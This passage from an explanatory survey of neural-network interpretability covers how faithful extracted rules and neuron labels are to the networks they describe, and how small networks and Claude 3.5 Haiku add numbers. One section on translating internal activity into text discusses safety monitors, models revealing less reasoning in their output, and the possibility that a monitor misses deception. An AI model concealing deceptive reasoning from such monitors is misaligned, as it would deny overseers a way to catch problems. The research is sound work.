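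All the models agree less with the networks on the other tweets. The drop is largest for the bag of words, from 65.3% to 42.8% for DistilGPT2. This suggests that explanations based on the emotion tweets are partly specific to those tweets, much like the simplified bracket models that failed on new patterns. The other tweets have no emotion labels, so the drop doesn't show whether the networks themselves do badly on them.

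Li and colleagues also tried converting only some of the layers, starting from the top. With order selection and only the last layer converted, DistilGPT2's accuracy was 75.9%, slightly higher than the original's 74.7%. Despite this similar accuracy, the converted network agreed with the original on only 89.9% of the tweets. NeuroLogic's rules also replace the end of a network's computation, so their agreement with DistilBERT might be similar, though that is a guess.

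DistilGPT2's agreement fell by about four points with each further layer, to 86.1%, 82.3%, 78.6%, 74.6% and 71.1%. A circuit for only the last layer is therefore fairly faithful but leaves the five layers below it unreadable, while a complete circuit mispredicts the network's answer for almost three tweets in ten.

### One tweet, read through the circuit

To show that people can read the circuits, Li and colleagues explain one decision of an order-selection circuit for DistilGPT2. The tweet is "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji, and its correct label is sadness. The circuit also chooses sadness, which finishes 495 votes ahead of joy. A total of 61 conditions hold, and three of them do most to put sadness ahead of joy:

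| Condition | Word in the tweet | Other words that meet it | Votes for sadness | Votes for joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A selected piece has code x | "exhausted" | "feel", "feeling", "alone" | +75 | −19 |
| A selected piece has code y | "cry" | "bad", "lack" | +37 | −50 |
| A selected piece is in state a | "exhausted" | "heart", "miss", "lost" | +79 | −3 |

This explanation is plausible, since most people would also point to "exhausted" and "cry". However, the three conditions contribute 94, 87 and 82 votes, a total of 263, to sadness's 495-vote lead over joy. Without them, sadness would still lead by 232 votes because of the other 58 conditions and the fixed starting votes. The short list of facts from which Li and colleagues say the answer follows therefore accounts for only about half of the lead.

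The names of the conditions also reflect only some of the word pieces they cover. DistilGPT2 has about 50,000 word pieces, and the circuit sorts them into 256 codes, so an average code covers almost 200 pieces. A reader would need the whole list for code x to know whether it is a category for loneliness or exhaustion, as "feel", "feeling" and "alone" suggest.

Li and colleagues claim that a reading of the circuit is exact for every decision the circuit makes, unlike a surrogate fitted beside the network. The reading is exact because the circuit computes its answer from these votes. They also claim that it explains the network layer by layer, because they fitted each layer of the circuit to the network's internal states. The evidence for this much bigger claim is weak.

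The complete order-selection circuit gives a different answer from DistilGPT2 on 29% of the test tweets, so an exact reading of the circuit explains an answer that the network never gave. On the other 71%, the network may have reached the same answer in another way. Although the circuit has a layer for each of the network's layers, it is still a surrogate because it replaces gradual attention weights with a yes-or-no selection, and because Li and colleagues refitted its rules to the circuit's own states after converting all the layers.

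The example doesn't include the network's label for the "exhausted" tweet. A useful test would be to replace "exhausted" with a neutral word in the input to both the circuit and the network, then compare how their outputs change. Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

### How the tweets were collected

TweetEval took its emotion tweets from a 2018 competition organised by Mohammad and colleagues. The competition's training data included tweets from 2016, and Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez (2017) explain in *Emotion Intensities in Tweets* how they collected them. For each emotion, they took 50 to 100 words from a thesaurus and searched Twitter for them. The words for sadness included "sad", "devastated", "crying", "heartbroken" and "grief". They kept at most 50 tweets per search word.

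In 1,030 of the tweets, the search word was among the hashtags at the end, as in "#sad". Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez made a copy of each of these tweets without that hashtag. Including these copies, their collection had 7,097 tweets, and all but the copies (about 85%) contained a search word.

This could well have helped to produce "sad at the end", although neither extraction project tested that. The search made emotional words much more common than in ordinary tweets, and the hashtags put many of them at the end. NeuroLogic can record that a word is a hashtag, but none of its top sadness patterns includes that information. The software may have split "#sad" into "#" and "sad", which would make a final hashtag count as "sad at the end".

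The way the tweets were collected may also explain only part of the pattern. People who write "sad" are often sad, wherever the tweets come from. The limit of 50 tweets stopped any one word from dominating, and if the copies without hashtags reached the later dataset, the networks' training also included the same tweets without the keyword. The more likely regularity in the dataset is that nearly every tweet contains an emotional word. A network that relies on such words could do well on these tweets but badly on sad tweets that contain none.

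One of NeuroLogic's patterns for joy reflects the collection method more clearly. In the third layer, the top word pieces for one neuron include "amazing", "live", "ly" and "musically", and the last three each switched the neuron 27 times. These look like fragments of an automatic announcement that about 27 users posted for live.ly, a video app from the company Musical.ly. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez allowed only one tweet per user for each search word, but that wouldn't exclude the same advertisement posted by many users. If this guess is right, part of what the network learned was to associate an app's advertising with joy.

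The choice of labels may matter too. The competition used 11 emotions and allowed several per tweet. *TweetEval* keeps only tweets with a single emotion, and only the four most common emotions, which don't include fear. This might be why "nightmare" and "anxiety" appear in the rules for sadness, since a network with no "fear" label has to give anxious tweets a different one. A reader who didn't know about the missing label could wrongly conclude that the network confuses anxiety with sadness.

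### How people read the same tweets

People use emotional keywords as well, and Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez measured how much. They showed people four tweets at a time and asked which author felt the most sadness and which the least. They used these choices to give each tweet a sadness score between 0 and 1. The sadness tweets included 90 pairs that differed only in the final hashtag.

Removing the hashtag lowered the score in 86% of the pairs and raised it in 11%. The average fell from 0.65 to 0.49, so the rest of the tweet still conveyed a fair amount of sadness. Across all the emotions in the study, the hashtag often had little effect when the other words already made the emotion clear, and a large effect when they didn't. "Sad at the end" is a plausible rule because people do use the word to judge sadness, but it leaves out how they weigh the word against its context.

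The tweet "I'm no longer sad" isn't sad, but it fits the pattern "sad at the end". NeuroLogic's word patterns can't express that "sad" is negated, because each contains just one word. This is a limit of the patterns and not necessarily of the network. In the last layer, "not" after the subject is one of the top patterns for optimism, so negation does affect some neurons. The patterns don't show whether the network combines "not" with the word that follows.

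Li and colleagues point out that a bag of words can't represent negation either, while their circuits can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". But "not" in a circuit only means that a condition is false, which differs from the word "not" in a sentence. Their worked example contains no negation, so it gives no evidence that the circuits handle it.

Irony is harder still. Someone who writes "Great, my flight is cancelled again. So happy" is probably angry. A reader can tell because they know what cancelled flights are like, but no list of emotional words contains that knowledge. The other TweetEval tasks include irony detection, but Li and colleagues report only one agreement figure for all the other tweets, so their results don't show whether the circuits agree with the networks on ironic ones.

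Researchers could test both the rules and the networks on sentences such as "I'm sad" and "I'm no longer sad". If a network labels both as sad, the keyword rule is faithful to it on these sentences and reveals a serious weakness. If the network labels only the first as sad, the keyword rule is wrong about the network. The 90 pairs with and without a hashtag would also be a good test if the network hadn't trained on them. If it gave both versions the same label in most pairs, it must be detecting sadness from the other words, as people often do.

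## Written descriptions of a language model's internal features

Geng and colleagues had only four emotions to explain. A general language model predicts the next word of any text, so researchers usually describe its parts instead of looking for one set of rules for everything it does. They attach a phrase such as "days of the week" to one internal value, and this label works as a rule: if the text mentions a day of the week, the value is high. A label can be faithful in the sense that it correctly predicts when the value is high, or in the sense that it correctly describes what the model uses the value for. Many labels are much better at predicting the value than at describing its use.

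### Neurons and learned features

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part made of neurons. In the simplest version, a neuron works like a hidden unit in the pneumonia network. It takes $x$, the model's list of numbers for the current word piece, and computes an activation $a = s(w \cdot x)$. It then adds $a$ times a fixed list $v$ to the numbers that the model passes to the next layer. The weights $w$ determine which texts activate the neuron, and $v$ determines what the neuron contributes to the output.

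Many neurons activate on texts that seem to have nothing in common. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts than neurons and therefore uses each neuron for several concepts. To get around this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites $x$ as a sum:

$$x \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned feature, and $f_j(x)$ is its activation. Training penalises large activations, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning even if the neurons don't.

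Researchers label neurons and features in the same way. They run a lot of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the neuron or feature most strongly. A person or another language model then describes what those passages have in common. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL.

### A BERT neuron with three meanings

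The passages can share a pattern that depends on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, questions paired with sentences from Wikipedia, Wikipedia itself, and a collection of books. For each dataset, they picked the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly, and people read them and noted any pattern.

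A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often had an obvious pattern, but its top sentences from another dataset had a different one. Neuron 221 seemed to have three meanings. Weighted combinations of neurons had the same problem.

The researchers propose three explanations. The first is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of the sentences people could write. Suppose a neuron responds to any short sentence. The sentences that activate it most might all be picture captions in an encyclopedia and shouted commands in a novel. A reader who saw only the novel would label the neuron "commands".

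The second is that BERT gives similar sentences similar internal values, so the sentences with the most extreme values in almost any direction are likely to resemble each other, even if the direction has no meaning. The third is that people sometimes see patterns in unrelated sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets. Their 2021 result concerns a model that is tiny by today's standards. Since then, researchers have measured how often labels fail, replaced some labels with explicit rules, and begun to argue that neurons are much easier to understand than results like theirs suggested.

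### Testing a label by prediction and by intervention

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 guess each neuron's activations from its label alone, then scored the label by the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Roughly 1,700 labels, the top 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of these in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

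The researchers tested each label in two ways. They had a language model write sentences containing words that fit the label, then checked whether the neuron activated on those words. They also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron, then checked whether the label fit them.

On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the words that fit their labels (the precision), and the labels fit 50% of the words that activated the neurons (the recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The labels were still informative, since the real pairs of labels and neurons had an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0 for random pairs. But among these labels, a higher GPT-4 score wasn't associated with a higher F1 score.

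Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score used ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the label fits them. The mistake shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is

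$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%.$$

The label would be wrong about half of the years it mentions and would nearly always pass.

The second part of the study examined what the model uses the neurons for. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers made such swaps for groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and places, in tasks such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital.

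Choosing the neurons with the best-scoring labels worked about as well as choosing neurons at random, though somewhat better for numbers. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words worked far better than either. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer.

That last result is weak evidence against the labels, because a model may store the same information in hundreds of neurons, and changing one would then have little effect even if its label were perfect. The comparison with random groups is stronger evidence against them, because an engineer who used the labels to choose which neurons to edit would mostly have done no better than one who chose at random.

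Some labels are also too vague to test. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not cover question marks. More than 30% of the labels contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, replaced labels with explicit rules. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small, then used the model's weights to work out which earlier words activate each feature. Leaving out some details, a feature's activation is

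$$\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i a_i u_i\Big)$$

where $a_i$ is the share of attention that goes to position $i$, and $u_i$ measures how far the word there promotes the feature (or suppresses it, if negative). The shares add up to 1.

A **skip-gram rule** predicts that a feature activates on one word if another word appeared anywhere before it. For example, one feature activates on "then" if "If" came earlier, as in "If that's his attitude, then".

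An **absence rule** says that a certain word prevents the activation. Another feature activates on "com" after "://", so it seems to mark the end of a web address. But it stays off for "http://twitter.com", because "twitter" draws attention away from "://". The published scores show how this could work. "Twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 compared with 0.079) but a value of −0.007, compared with 0.119. Suppose the strengths of the features involved multiply both attention scores by 100, and no other words matter. "Twitter" then gets $e^{9.7-7.9} \approx 6$ times as much attention as "://", and the sum falls from 0.119 to

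$$0.14 \times 0.119 + 0.86 \times (-0.007) \approx 0.011.$$

Most of the drop comes from the lost attention, since "twitter" itself suppresses the feature only slightly.

A **counting rule** depends on how often a word occurs. For example, one feature tends to activate more strongly when "games" has appeared several times. Friedman and colleagues found only a few such rules.

Someone who labels features by reading their top passages can't discover an absence rule, because the passages that would reveal it don't activate the feature. They would label the web-address feature "end of a web address", and a reader would wrongly expect it to activate on Twitter links.

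Such exceptions seem to be common. Over a quarter of first-layer features have a distracting word like "twitter" according to the paper's abstract, and over a third according to its introduction. The share rises in later layers. The researchers identified these words from the weights, using only the strongest pair of words for each feature. To check the first-layer results, they added the distracting word to the start of passages that activated the feature. The average activation fell with each copy they added, up to four. In ordinary text, 5% to 25% of the passages that match a skip-gram rule also contain the distracting word.

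Friedman and colleagues report that about 100 skip-gram rules are enough to describe most of the features well. They plot precision and recall as curves instead of giving one overall figure. Adding rules improves the match between the rules and the feature. Choosing rules by their measured influence on the feature gives higher recall with few rules, but lower precision, than choosing them by weight size. The rules describe features in later layers less well.

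The precision is probably too high, for a reason the researchers partly acknowledge. They tested the rules on the passages with the highest activations and on random passages with no activation. Random passages rarely contain near misses such as Twitter links, so a rule that ignores the exception loses almost no precision. The researchers also count precision as 1 when a set of rules never predicts an activation.

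A hundred rules per feature is also a lot to read. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each with an autoencoder of 2,048 features, so describing every feature could take 29 million rules. Only the first layer's rules are directly about words, while those in later layers refer to other features, which need their own descriptions.

### Code for single neurons and weights

A readable program can describe a model's activity without describing what controls it. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) summarises 27 neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small as a short piece of pseudocode, which begins by checking whether one "exception" neuron is active. Switching this neuron off changes a standard measure of the model's prediction error by less than 0.1%, although a programmer would expect it to disable everything under the "if". Balogh calls the program "diagnostic, not causal". The layer's other 3,000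 or so neurons have no such description.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested when individual weights matter by removing them. They studied small transformers trained to have about 98% or 99% of their weights equal to zero. They set one of the remaining weights to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python conditions describing those places. For one weight in a model trained on Python code, the best condition was that the current word is "import" or "from".

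To score a condition $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ holds and measured the prediction error again:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{E_f - E_0}{E_\varnothing - E_0}$$

Here $E_0$ is the normal error, $E_\varnothing$ is the error without the weight, and $E_f$ is the error when the weight works only where $f$ holds. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.001, the recovery is 90%. Recovery should be low when the weight works only where $f$ doesn't hold. A weight passed if recovery was at least 75% in the first case and at most 25% in the second. The condition also had to hold in no more than half of all places, which excludes "always". For the "import" condition, the two figures were 100% and 0%.

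The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight counts only if its average over ten new samples of text was reliably high enough.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary, general text | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

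For the ordinary model of general text, nearly all the apparent explanations held only on the text that had produced them, much like the labels for BERT's neurons. A far larger share of the sparse models' explanations also held on new samples. But those samples came from the same kind of text, so the test doesn't show whether the conditions hold on other kinds.

These conditions describe when a weight matters but not what it does. They mostly check for particular words or neighbouring words, so a weight whose role depends on meaning would fail the test even if a person could easily describe that role. Pass rates also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the conditions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

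The method can reveal details that a neuron's label would leave out. One neuron in the code model activates mostly on numbers, so "digits" would be a natural label. Its nine nonzero input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

### Do most neurons have one job?

By late 2026, several researchers were arguing that ordinary neurons are easier to understand than the field had thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from learned features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata had started the 2023 OpenAI labelling project, which found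 only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough figure because it depends on how one counts weak activations and what one counts as a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself". One could call that one job with an offshoot or two jobs. Someone who labelled the neuron from two datasets, one full of home repairs and one full of odd spellings, might also see it as a BERT-style illusion.

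Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested new labels that AI agents wrote after running experiments on neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a label, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, and the label "the years 2000 and 2001" would pass it too, because random text rarely mentions 2001.

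Their other two tests are harder to pass with a bad label. In one, the researchers removed a neuron's activations and put in ones predicted from its label, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. In the other, text written using the labels activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word pieces. These results are much better than those of Huang and colleagues, although the models and tests differ. The 73% applies to strong activations, which also affect the model's predictions most. Removing the weakest 92% of activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

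In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Without that shared word, the inputs that activate it can look like a random mixture. The neuron's automatic label describes only when it activates and doesn't mention "John".

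This doesn't refute the BERT result, because "at once" allows a neuron to contribute different things in different texts, and the "John" neuron shows that a label based on activating passages can still fail to describe what a neuron does. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of "one meaning". A neuron may respond to a coherent set of texts without playing a single role in the computation, or play a single role while responding to texts that have no clear theme.

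The choice of text also remains a problem. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Cammarata and Tigges, points out that people want interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A label that works on ordinary text may be least reliable in those situations.

For some purposes, a label only has to help someone find a useful neuron. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap test neurons as detectors of harmful text. An AI agent or a simple search had chosen the neurons, partly by their labels. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

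### Translating internal activity into text

A monitor can translate a model's internal activity into words while the model works, instead of labelling each part in advance. The Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic, is a simple version. It estimates how small changes in a middle layer affect the output, averages this over many texts, and uses the result to list words for the concepts active in that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that mostly discards the very noisy cases from these averages and filters out spurious words. They report that it more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The filtering makes the list easier to read, but it could also remove a strange word that, like the asthma rule, was a sign of trouble.

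Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic wants such tools now because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less about how they reached an answer. The team has shifted its effort away from a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult, towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is one of the more promising approaches, and some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models already rely on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation that mentions deception is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of anything alarming is not enough to rule out a problem.

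## How networks add numbers, and how a language model says it does

Studying how a network adds is much easier than checking whether one of its internal features represents "deception", because people agree on the right answer to a sum but disagree about what counts as deception. With small numbers, researchers can also run a network on every possible sum. They have worked out in some detail how a few networks add, and have compared one language model's computation with its own explanation of it. Since every correct method gives the same sum, a faithful explanation has to describe how the network reaches it.

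### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 + 20 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 7. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. They trained the transformer on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest.

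At first the network only memorised the training questions, so it soon answered all of them correctly but did badly on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

By analysing the finished network's weights, Nanda and colleagues found that it places the numbers around a circle. Number $a$ sits at the angle $\theta_a = w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency, which sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle. To add two numbers, it adds their angles using formulas from school trigonometry, such as

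$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

It then gives every candidate answer $c$ a score,

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are fixed weights, and outputs the candidate with the highest score. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at a whole number of turns. Here that happens only when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, so every term peaks at the right answer.

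The same procedure works for a modulus of 7. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 when all weights equal 1. The sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2.

| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
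| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Each frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but adding the frequencies together widens the margin. With a modulus of 113, one frequency would be nearly useless in practice, because the right answer would score 1 and the next best 0.998. The network mainly uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, their sum gives the right answer a score of 5 and the next best about 2.6.

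### Removing the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested this description by intervening on the network and measuring its loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct answer less probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores increased the loss substantially, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas, each built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency, raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

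These results are much stronger evidence than a pattern in the weights, because the formulas can replace the parts they describe. The cosine formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores and has a lower loss than the network, so the network must also be doing something the formula leaves out. This might include traces of memorised answers.

The rule "the remainder of a + b" is completely faithful to the network's outputs. The average loss on the test questions was 0.00000024, and a single wrong answer among the roughly 8,900 questions would have made it more than 300 times higher. But the rule doesn't describe the circular procedure that produces those outputs, and it couldn't have revealed how the network changed during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network gradually switched from memorised answers to the circular procedure, while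 the loss on both sets of questions stayed flat.

### Different procedures with the same answers

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that not all of them used this procedure, which the researchers call the Clock. The Clock has to multiply values derived from the two numbers, which a transformer can do with attention. When the researchers fixed one network's attention weights at a constant value, it still learned to add perfectly, but with a procedure they call the Pizza.

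The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For all pairs with the same answer, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. For one circle, the two procedures give these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

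The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2. With $k=1$, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart. With $k=2$, the Pizza's scores are 0.62 for 5 + 4 and 0.90 for 6 + 3, so a second circle helps with sums like 6 + 3 that score low on the first.

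Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by removing circles. With one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8%, and its errors depended on the distance between the two numbers. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this one-circle network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. With three circles left, accuracy was 91.4% for the Pizza network and 100% for the Clock network.

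The intact networks give the same answer to every possible question, so no rule about questions and answers can distinguish them. The same was true of the first section's two imaginary pneumonia networks, which got the same information from different entries. Telling the Clock from the Pizza requires examining the scores behind the answers or intervening inside the network. For example, damaging one circle affects different sums in each network.

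Small design choices affect which procedure a network learns. One-layer networks that rely more on attention tend to learn the Clock, and wider ones tend to learn the Pizza. But only about a third of the one-layer transformers in the study arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. The rest used lines and other shapes that the researchers left for later work. Even for this tiny task, then, most networks may use procedures that researchers don't yet understand well.

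Whether two procedures count as different also depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm despite their low-level differences. This claim is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' results, but someone who wants to predict the effect of removing a circle needs the low-level details.

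A procedure can also look incomprehensible because researchers analyse it with the wrong tool. Earlier work suggested that networks multiply modulo a prime in a messier way than they add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that one such network turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so multiplying them means adding the exponents 2 and 3 to get $3^5$, which is 5 modulo 7. Once the researchers ordered the numbers by their exponents, the network's circles became visible.

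### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, among thousands of other skills. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They traced how it answers "36+59" in four steps:

1. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features that are rarely active and easier to label.
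2. They ran the replacement on the sum. They kept the attention weights from the original model and added correction terms wherever the replacement's values differed from the original's.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then removed the small contributions and grouped similar features by hand. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
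4. They changed features in the original model and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

The labels were unusually reliable for arithmetic because the researchers charted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, instead of reading a sample of passages. From passages alone, they had at first concluded that a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" meant "the sum ends in 5".

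The graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activating a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other determines the last digit, with features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activating a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

This method needs no separate carrying step. The last-digit path can ignore the 1 in 15 because the size estimate already includes it. The method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would be too far off, because the closest number ending in 5 is 85.

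The interventions mostly supported the graph. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92. The two paths seem to be separate, but the graph isn't precise enough to predict every answer.

### What the graph could be missing

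Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. Even there, they think it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The graph describes the replacement model, which can compute the same values in a different way from the original, and it doesn't explain why attention goes where it does. So in principle the graph could be missing a carrying step.

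*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that look inside models, searched for such a step in one of Meta's Llama models. Its researchers ran the model on pairs of sums, one with a carry and one without, and copied internal values from one run to the other. They seemed at first to have found the carry in the middle layers, but in these pairs the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did. In 34 + 52 = 86 and 34 + 59 = 93, for example, a value that holds the tens digit would pass the test as well as one that holds the carry. The test failed completely on random pairs, in which the answer didn't depend on the carry in this way.

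This makes a human-style carry less likely in that model, though it can't rule one out in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also shows that an intervention, like a correlation, can support the wrong explanation if two things always change together in the examples.

### Many heuristics or one procedure

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes arithmetic in four other language models as a "bag of heuristics". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the second half of the model were enough to produce most of the correct answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". Each neuron adds a little to the scores of some answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron might raise the scores of results from 150 to 180, another the scores of results ending in 8, and a third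 the scores of results below 165. Only 158 would get a higher score from all three, even though none of them computes the answer.

To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and fell less on other sums. The drop was only partial because neurons for other patterns still supported the right answer and some neurons don't follow their pattern consistently. A neuron counted as following a pattern if its overlap with that pattern was above 60%, so a label such as "the first number is even" can be wrong about quite a few sums.

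The heuristics explain the model's mistakes less well. Sums that the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than sums it got right. The neurons gave the correct answer only slightly less total support when the model was wrong.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that three language models add with the Clock algorithm. This seems to contradict the heuristics study, which included two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent numbers on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a line. Together, the circles and line form a generalised helix.

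On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Adding the angles gives 1.5 turns, which ends at the same place as half a turn, the position of 5. The extra full turn, which corresponds to the carry, disappears. The circle with period 100 puts the sum at 0.95 of a turn, but neighbouring numbers there are only 3.6 degrees apart, so this circle is better for a rough estimate.

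In their main test, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with a wrong first number, then inserted the helix values for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 points when they inserted the model's real internal values. The helix therefore captures most of the information the model uses for addition. The evidence for the Clock procedure is weaker, because they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles. They accept that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

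The heuristic and Clock accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron that responds when the sum ends in 5 as a heuristic, but its response also repeats with period 10, which fits the Clock. Claude's last-digit and size paths fit either description. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats a unified account as an open problem.

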